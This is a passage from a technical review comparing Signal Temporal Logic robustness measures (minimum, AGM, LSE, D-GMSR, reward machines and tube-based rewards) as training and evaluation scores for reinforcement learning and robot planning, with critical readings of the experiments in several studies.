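Final robustness alone did badly even when the state contained the necessary memory, and the right reward did equally badly without that memory. So a good robustness formula is not enough by itself. We can't tell from the first row how much of the failure was due to masking, because the reward also arrived only at the end. To separate the two causes, Meng and colleagues would have had to test an averaged robustness score at the final step or a minimum at every step.

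The method doesn't yet cover "or" or "always eventually", and the experiments used at most five visit times. It also still relies on exact robustness outside the reward, because during training the program saves and reuses the schedules that produced the highest robustness.

### Robustness as a trigger

A *reward machine* is another way to give an agent memory. It is a small diagram of stages, such as "looking for the key" and "holding the key", with rewards on the transitions between them. The agent observes both the current stage and the state of the environment, so a standard algorithm can learn from the rewards.

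Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use STL formulas to trigger the transitions of a reward machine. Since the run is unfinished, they compute an interval that must contain the final robustness. A transition can occur when the lower end of the interval rises to a threshold or the upper end falls to one. The minimum still determines each formula's robustness, but the robustness affects the reward only by crossing the threshold. Several machines can run at once, and the total reward is a weighted sum of their outputs.

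This avoids masking between machines but brings back the weights that a robustness score was supposed to replace. In a driving simulation, the machines reward driving fast and using the right lane, and penalise staying too close to another car. Changing the weights shifts the agent's priorities. For example, the agent satisfied the right-lane formula at different rates depending on the penalty for staying out of that lane.

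Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use only short formulas as triggers, with horizons of up to 10 steps in the driving task. They use formulas with 100-step horizons only for evaluation, because their robustness gives little information about the outcome until most of the run is over.

A cart-pole experiment shows how summing rewards over time can lead an agent to leave a task unfinished. The cart had to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there. The agent earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. Some policies reached A but never went on to B, because they could collect 2 per step without risking a fall on the way.

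A second machine fixed this by adding a formula for being stuck, which is true if the cart starts a 300-step stay on the left side between steps 100 and 200. When the formula became true, the episode ended and the agent lost up to 100 steps of reward. All 10 training runs with this formula reached a total of about 3,000, while some runs without it stayed at about 800.

In a grid world, the agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On the largest grid, all five training runs with the reward machine succeeded, and the average reward was 0.979. Standard PPO averaged 0.197 with a standard deviation of 0.440, which is what one success and four complete failures would produce. The agent with the reward machine was rewarded for finding the key and also observed the current stage, so the experiment doesn't show which helped more.

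### Robustness for evaluation only

Bozkurt and colleagues make the probability of satisfaction their main objective and use robustness scores only to evaluate the finished policies. They reject expected robustness because very high scores in a few runs can hide frequent violations, as the risky policy illustrates.

Their reward machine comes directly from the formula. A program first translates the formula into an automaton, a set of locations with a clock and rules for moving between them. Some locations count as accepting, which means that the requirement is currently in good order. The program then treats the operators as follows:

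- For "or", the agent chooses which branch to follow, as an extra action.
- For "and", the automaton splits into copies that must all succeed, and the copies share the weight of the original.
- At each step, the reward is a fixed number, for example 0.1, multiplied by the total weight in accepting locations.

The machine replaces the minimum over conjuncts with an average over copies. It accounts for the size of a margin by simulating noise, in which each predicate is true with a probability that increases with its value. A robot well inside a region therefore receives a higher reward than one at the edge.

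In their worked example, a robot must eventually stay within 1 unit of position 4, and whenever it leaves this region, it must return within 1 time unit. At position 3.1, the robot is only 0.1 inside the edge, so the machine counts it as inside with probability 0.6. Half of the remaining 0.4 weight stays in an accepting location to detect later departures, and the other half moves to a new copy with a timer for the return. The new copy is not yet accepting, so the reward falls from 0.1 to 0.08.

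Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Below that maximum, averaging over copies weakens the guarantee. Suppose four requirements have equal weight. A policy that always meets three of them and always fails the fourth should get about 0.75, although it never satisfies the formula. A policy that meets all four in 70% of runs and none in the others should get about 0.7.

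The automaton can handle nested formulas without storing every past state, but its list of copies can grow without limit, so the program keeps at most a fixed number of copies and treats any others as failures. This can lower a successful policy's return but can't raise a failed policy's return to 1.

The experiments required an agent to visit two opposite regions in order while staying within safe limits. A harder version also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Bozkurt and colleagues report that their method achieved higher satisfaction rates and robustness than existing robustness-based rewards. This suggests that a learner doesn't need to maximise robustness to achieve it. However, their graphs make all the methods look more stable than they were, because the smoothing replaces each value with the highest one nearby before averaging.

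### Rewards from a tube

Jagabathula and colleagues also avoid computing robustness during training. Before learning starts, a separate program constructs a tube, a region of the state space that moves and changes shape over time. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. The current state and time are enough to determine whether the agent is inside, so the state doesn't have to include history.

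For a round tube, the reward at each step is the radius minus the distance from the centre. For a box-shaped tube, it is a weighted sum of the distances to the nearer wall in each dimension of the state. These distances are negative outside the tube. The reward takes a minimum only over the two opposite walls in each dimension.

Summing over dimensions lets a margin in one dimension offset a violation in another at the same moment. If the weights are equal, a cart that is 0.5 inside its position limits and a pole that is 0.2 outside its angle limits give a positive reward of 0.3, even though the state is outside the tube. A round tube doesn't have this problem. But both versions add rewards over time, so an agent can gain from briefly leaving the tube if that leads to a better position later.

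The tube also commits the agent to one way of satisfying the formula. In a spacecraft task with two possible intermediate targets, the tube must lead through one of them. If the craft can't follow that route, the agent gets no reward for discovering the other.

Jagabathula and colleagues demonstrate the method on a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft. Building each tube took a minute or less, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. The spacecraft stayed within its control effort limits, which an earlier tube-based controller exceeded. They show trajectories but do not report success rates over repeated tests.

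The cart-pole left its tube slightly between 10 and 12 seconds, when the cart had to stay in its first target region. Jagabathula and colleagues present its return to the tube as an advantage over controllers that break down at the boundary, but acknowledge that even a brief excursion could cause a collision in a safety-critical system. The guarantee no longer applies once the system leaves the tube, though the formula may still have been satisfied, since the tube can be narrower than the formula requires.

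### Training with one score and testing with another

When a reward adds up subgoals, copies or distances to a wall, a high return no longer proves that a run satisfied the formula, so the designer needs a separate test. Exact robustness works well for this because its sign shows whether the run satisfied the formula and its size shows the margin. Masking and late results don't matter in a test because the policy is no longer learning.

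The average of these test scores is not enough, because it would again favour the risky policy. The share of successful runs distinguishes the risky policy from the steady one, and the lowest scores show how badly the failures went. Among successful runs, the exact margins show which policy leaves more room for disturbances.

The same applies when a designer chooses among versions saved during training. A designer who selects by an averaged reward may pick a version that succeeds by larger margins but fails more often. Selecting by the success rate avoids this, but requires enough runs to measure that rate accurately. Bozkurt and colleagues evaluated each version on 100 runs, and at a true success rate of 95%, the measured rate can easily be off by 4 percentage points. Choosing the best of many such measurements also favours lucky results, so the chosen policy needs a final test on new runs.

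## What have direct comparisons of these measures found?

Only a few studies change the measure while keeping the task and the algorithm fixed. Most use one or two simulated tasks, and their results conflict on whether averaging helps.

### Choosing a common yardstick

Scores from different measures are not on a common scale. Trajectory C scores 0.1 under the minimum, 0.330 under D-GMSR and 0.412 under AGM robustness. So a learner that reaches 0.1 under the minimum and one that reaches 0.4 under AGM robustness may have learned the same behaviour.

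A plan with a higher score under one measure can perform worse than a plan with a lower score under another. In a noise test by Mehdipour and colleagues, a plan with an LSE score of 0.292 failed more often than one with an AGM score of 0.173.

Dividing each score by its highest possible value doesn't make the measures comparable. For "eventually reach the goal", half the maximum exact robustness means the robot got halfway from the edge of the goal area to its centre, while half the maximum AGM score could mean it spent half the time window at the centre. Scoring every trajectory with one of the competing measures puts the results on one scale, but it favours the learner that trained on that measure.

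The sign of a measure is a fairer basis for comparison. Varnai and Dimarogonas compare measures by when the task becomes satisfied, because all sign-preserving measures cross zero at the same point. Log-sum-exp (LSE) can cross zero too early or too late, so comparisons that include it must use the exact robustness to determine which trajectories succeed.

For a learner, the useful metrics are the share of independent runs that end in success and the number of trials before the first success. If some runs never succeed, leaving them out of the second metric makes an unreliable measure look fast. For a plan that has to withstand disturbances, the natural metric is the share of disturbed runs that still satisfy the formula.

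Differences in scale also affect training. A target such as "a score of at least 0.05" is a different requirement under each measure. If the objective subtracts control effort from the score, effort has more influence under a measure that produces smaller scores.

### A learner with a misleading alternative

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested the minimum, AGM robustness and their own measure on a simulated robot with a top speed of 1 unit per second. The robot starts midway between two circular regions, each with a radius of 0.2. For every starting time in the first 6 seconds, it must visit both regions within the next 4 seconds. It should also use little control effort and achieve a robustness of at least 0.05.

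The task has two candidate solutions, but only one is feasible. The other would require the robot to cover 1.11 units in a second, slightly more than it can. A learner whose early improvements lead toward the infeasible solution can therefore get stuck near it.

The learning algorithm, PI² (policy improvement with path integrals), samples controllers close to the current one and moves towards those with the lowest cost. The cost combines control effort with a penalty for negative robustness. In some runs, a feedback controller also guided the robot by trying to keep each predicate above a limit that changed over time. The table shows the share of 25 runs that found a feasible solution.

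| Guidance | Minimum | AGM | Varnai–Dimarogonas measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84% | 48% | 60% |
| weak | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| strong | 100% | 92% | 100% |

The clearest difference is with weak guidance, where AGM robustness succeeded in 7 of 25 runs and the other two measures succeeded in all 25. The minimum's lead over the new measure without guidance, 21 successes to 15, is less certain, because two equally good measures would differ by at least that much in about one comparison in nine. AGM's drop from 12 successes without guidance to 7 with weak guidance could also easily be chance.

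The new measure reached satisfaction 20–25% sooner than the minimum, but this counts only successful runs. Without guidance, the new measure succeeded in 15 runs and the minimum in 21, and the new measure may have failed in the cases that would have taken longest. With weak or strong guidance, the comparison is fair because both measures succeeded in every run.

Varnai and Dimarogonas offer two conjectures about why AGM performed poorly. The learner may handle the jump at the boundary badly, or AGM robustness may reward large gains on individual conjuncts too much and draw the learner towards the infeasible plan. Repeating the experiment with a generalized mean of order 0 could separate the two explanations, because that mean also averages but doesn't jump.

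The target of 0.05 is a third possible explanation. The distance of 1.11 units comes from applying this target to exact robustness, which requires the robot to enter each region by 0.05 units. If the learner applied the same target to the AGM score, the task would be much harder. AGM averages the "eventually" score over 4 seconds, and no moment can score more than 0.2. An average of 0.05 therefore requires the robot to spend about a second at the centre of each region in a typical window, and it also needs time to travel between regions.

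The misprint in the paper's AGM formula adds further doubt, because the paper doesn't state whether the code has the same error. If it does, the experiment tested a faulty score instead of AGM robustness.

### Tuning a robot arm

Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, found a different ranking. They simulated a seven-joint arm whose hand had to visit one region between 3 and 4 seconds, a second between 8 and 10, and a third between 13 and 15. The arm made three movements, and an optimiser chose the duration and two-dimensional end position of each, nine numbers in all.

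They used two optimisers that need only the final score of each attempt. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next attempt. *CMA-ES*, an evolutionary method, samples attempts from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best ones.

The six measures were exact robustness, LSE, the measure of Gilpin and colleagues, AGM robustness, the Varnai–Dimarogonas measure and an averaged score that combines the size of a success with its timing. The table shows the share of attempts that met all the requirements and which attempt was the first to do so.

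| Measure | Bayesian: successful attempts | Bayesian: first success | CMA-ES: successful attempts | CMA-ES: first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact robustness | 12.7% | 75 | 1.7% | 58 |
| LSE | 10.0% | 68 | 5.0% | 48 |
| Gilpin and colleagues | 29.9% | 33 | 3.5% | 32 |
| averaged score | 9.9% | 85 | 0% | never |
| AGM | 20.0% | 39 | 3.7% | 50 |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas | 27.4% | 51 | 6.7% | 29 |

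Here AGM robustness did better than exact robustness with both optimisers. Bayesian optimisation found a successful motion 42 attempts earlier with Gilpin and colleagues' measure than with exact robustness. Each attempt took about 25 minutes to simulate, so this saved roughly 17 hours.

Unlike those of Varnai and Dimarogonas, these percentages measure the share of attempts within an optimisation that succeeded, not the share of independent optimisations that did. Early attempts are mostly exploration, so even a very good optimiser would have a rate well below 100%.

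The optimisations also differed in length. Dhonthi and colleagues planned 60 attempts for each but ran some until they converged. The Bayesian optimisation with exact robustness first succeeded at attempt 75, so it ran longer than planned. Longer optimisations tend to have higher success rates because they include more late attempts, when the optimiser has usually found a good region.

The CMA-ES rates are based on very few successes. Out of 60 attempts, 1.67% is one success and 6.67% is four, so exact robustness and the best measure could differ by only three successes. The paper concludes that the Varnai–Dimarogonas measure finds a solution "all the time", but it reports only one result per optimiser, with no repeated optimisations and no measure of spread.

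LSE and the measure of Gilpin and colleagues also have sharpness parameters, which Dhonthi and colleagues say need tuning for each problem. Their paper doesn't list the values they used, and different values could move either measure up or down the ranking.

The first-success column is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on how long the optimisation continued afterwards. Exact robustness ranked fifth out of six with both optimisers, and the measures of Gilpin and colleagues and of Varnai and Dimarogonas were in the top three both times. These results are only weak evidence because they come from one task.

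Differences between the tasks may explain why the two studies disagree about AGM robustness. In the arm task, the hand visits each region once, in a separate time window, so progress towards one region seldom hinders reaching the others, and rewarding partial progress helps. In the two-region task, the robot has to keep leaving each region to reach the other in time, and early progress can lead to the infeasible plan. AGM robustness also rewards staying in a region, which conflicts with the need to leave.

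The arm results are also weak evidence against the idea that AGM's jump alone caused its failures. Bayesian optimisation usually assumes that similar attempts get similar scores, so it should have trouble with a jump too. But AGM robustness produced its first success after 39 attempts, compared with 75 for exact robustness.

### Plans under added noise

Mehdipour and colleagues tested whether averaging makes a finished plan more reliable. Their robot had to visit two square regions, each 1 unit wide, the first between steps 1 and 5 and the second between steps 6 and 10. Gradient ascent on the LSE score produced a plan that reached the centre of each region at a single step, while gradient ascent on the AGM score produced one that also passed through the centres but stayed in the first region for two steps and in the second for three.

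They then added random noise to the controls of both plans and simulated the results 100 times. The LSE plan failed in 58% of the simulations and the AGM plan in 41%. If each figure comes from 100 runs, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper describes the AGM figure as an average over different noise levels but doesn't list them.

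The paper's conclusion describes this as an advantage over traditional robustness, although the experiment used LSE instead. Using LSE may not have changed the result. The LSE plan had an exact robustness of 0.5, the highest possible value in a region 1 unit wide, so an exact optimiser could have returned the same plan. It could also have returned a plan that stayed longer, since both plans would have the same exact score.

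Both plans passed through the centres, so they had the same exact margin, but they failed at different rates. The margin doesn't measure how likely a plan is to survive disturbances larger than the margin, and extra steps inside a region help with those. Haghighi and colleagues found the same pattern with cumulative robustness. Plans made with it also stayed longer and succeeded more often under noise.

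Extra steps protected the robot less here than they would have if its position errors at different steps had been independent. The robot followed a fixed list of controls and never corrected its position, so an error at one step shifted every later position. If the noise at each step is independent, the position errors at steps 7 and 9 have a correlation of 0.88, so a robot that misses the region at step 7 will probably miss it at step 9 too.

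A controller that measures its position and replans would remove much of this accumulated error and probably reduce both failure rates, but the experiment doesn't show whether the AGM plan would keep its advantage. The task also suits averaging, because it has two "eventually" requirements. An "always" requirement fails if one step is bad, however good the others are, so averaging may not give the same benefit there.

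### Planning with gradients

In the only direct comparison by Uzun and colleagues, the vehicle path reached the circle with D-GMSR but not with the smoothed maximum. This shows that the smoothed maximum can cause a failure that D-GMSR avoids, but not how often that happens. The comparison used one starting path and one sharpness setting. Both measures could have succeeded from a starting path on which a different position was closest to the circle. Uzun and colleagues did not test a lower sharpness, AGM robustness or an exact solver on this problem.

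Their two larger demonstrations used D-GMSR alone. In one, a quadrotor had to keep its speed below 1 metre per second until it had spent 11 consecutive time steps at a charging station. The solver found a flight that entered the station at step 5 and stayed until step 15. In the other, a rocket had to land using as little fuel as possible while obeying 14 conditional rules, such as shutting down two of its three engines once its speed fell below 35 metres per second.

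Both plans met the requirements at the 21 time steps that the solver checked, but between steps the quadrotor exceeded its speed limit and the rocket exceeded the limit on its engine angle. These demonstrations show that D-GMSR can handle realistic dynamics and long formulas, but not that it handles them better than other measures, because they didn't test another measure on the same problems.

A more recent comparison by Damera and colleagues found that neither a smoothed minimum nor an average was consistently better. They ran the same solver on the task with two robot arms that share a hand-off zone, with the sound LSE and with generalized-mean robustness of orders 0 and 1. The table shows how many times the solver updated the plan before finishing.

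| Starting plan | Time steps | Sound LSE | Generalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan from the previous control period | 100 | 67 | 75 |
| plan from the previous control period | 200 | 144 | 135 |
| plan from the previous control period | 400 | 142 | 175 |
| reference motion | 100 | 96 | 126 |
| reference motion | 200 | 277 | 228 |
| reference motion | 400 | 187 | 228 |
| reference motion, with one arm delayed | 200 | 183 to 208 | no solution within 3,000 |

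The sound LSE needed fewer updates in four of the first six cases, but the differences are moderate and do not all favor it. In the last row, which covers three delays of different lengths, the solver found a plan for each delay with the sound LSE but for none with the generalized mean. This may be partly because the slope of a geometric mean becomes very steep as one of its terms approaches zero.

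The failures are more striking because the requirement was easier to meet with the generalized mean. The solver had to keep every conjunct's score at 0.02 or above, which guarantees an exact robustness of at least 0.02 with the sound LSE but not with the generalized mean. Setting the target in exact robustness would have made the two problems equivalent.

Solver settings had a larger effect than the choice of measure. The counts in the table come from a solver that estimates second derivatives from successive gradients. When Damera and colleagues supplied exact second derivatives and started from the previous plan, the sound LSE and sparsemax both needed only 3 updates at every horizon. Sparsemax was faster because each update took less time.

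They tested the finished plans in a rigid-body simulation with a delayed arm, checking the arms' actual motion against the exact semantics. All 33 "until" requirements and all 21 requirements to reach a waypoint held, whether the planner used sparsemax or the sound LSE. The choice between these two measures therefore affected computing time but not success on this task.

### Past events and deep reinforcement learning

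*Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) changes which part of a run counts instead of how the requirements combine. It addresses a problem that arises when a controller replans during a run. Suppose a robot has already passed an obstacle with a clearance score of 0.05. Under the minimum, the whole run can score at most 0.05, so keeping a larger distance from the next obstacle doesn't raise the score.

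*Robustness-to-go* depends only on the rest of the trajectory and on a formula updated to describe what remains to be done. The paper that proposes it compares it with other robustness measures in simulations of model predictive control, and reports better performance than with traditional robustness. This suggests that past events cause some of the minimum's problems in replanning. A designer can remove those events from the score without averaging the conjuncts.

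A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains a deep reinforcement learning agent on the same task with several of these measures. Meng and colleagues kept exact robustness as the final score in all their variants. Bozkurt and colleagues changed the score, but they also changed the agent's memory and the timing of its rewards.

The PI² experiment is therefore the closest available evidence for reinforcement learning. PI² adjusts a controller's parameters directly from the costs of sampled runs, while PPO, a deep reinforcement learning method, also relies on a neural network that has to fit any jump in the score. AGM robustness could do worse with PPO than it did with PI², or the network could smooth out the jump and reduce the problem.
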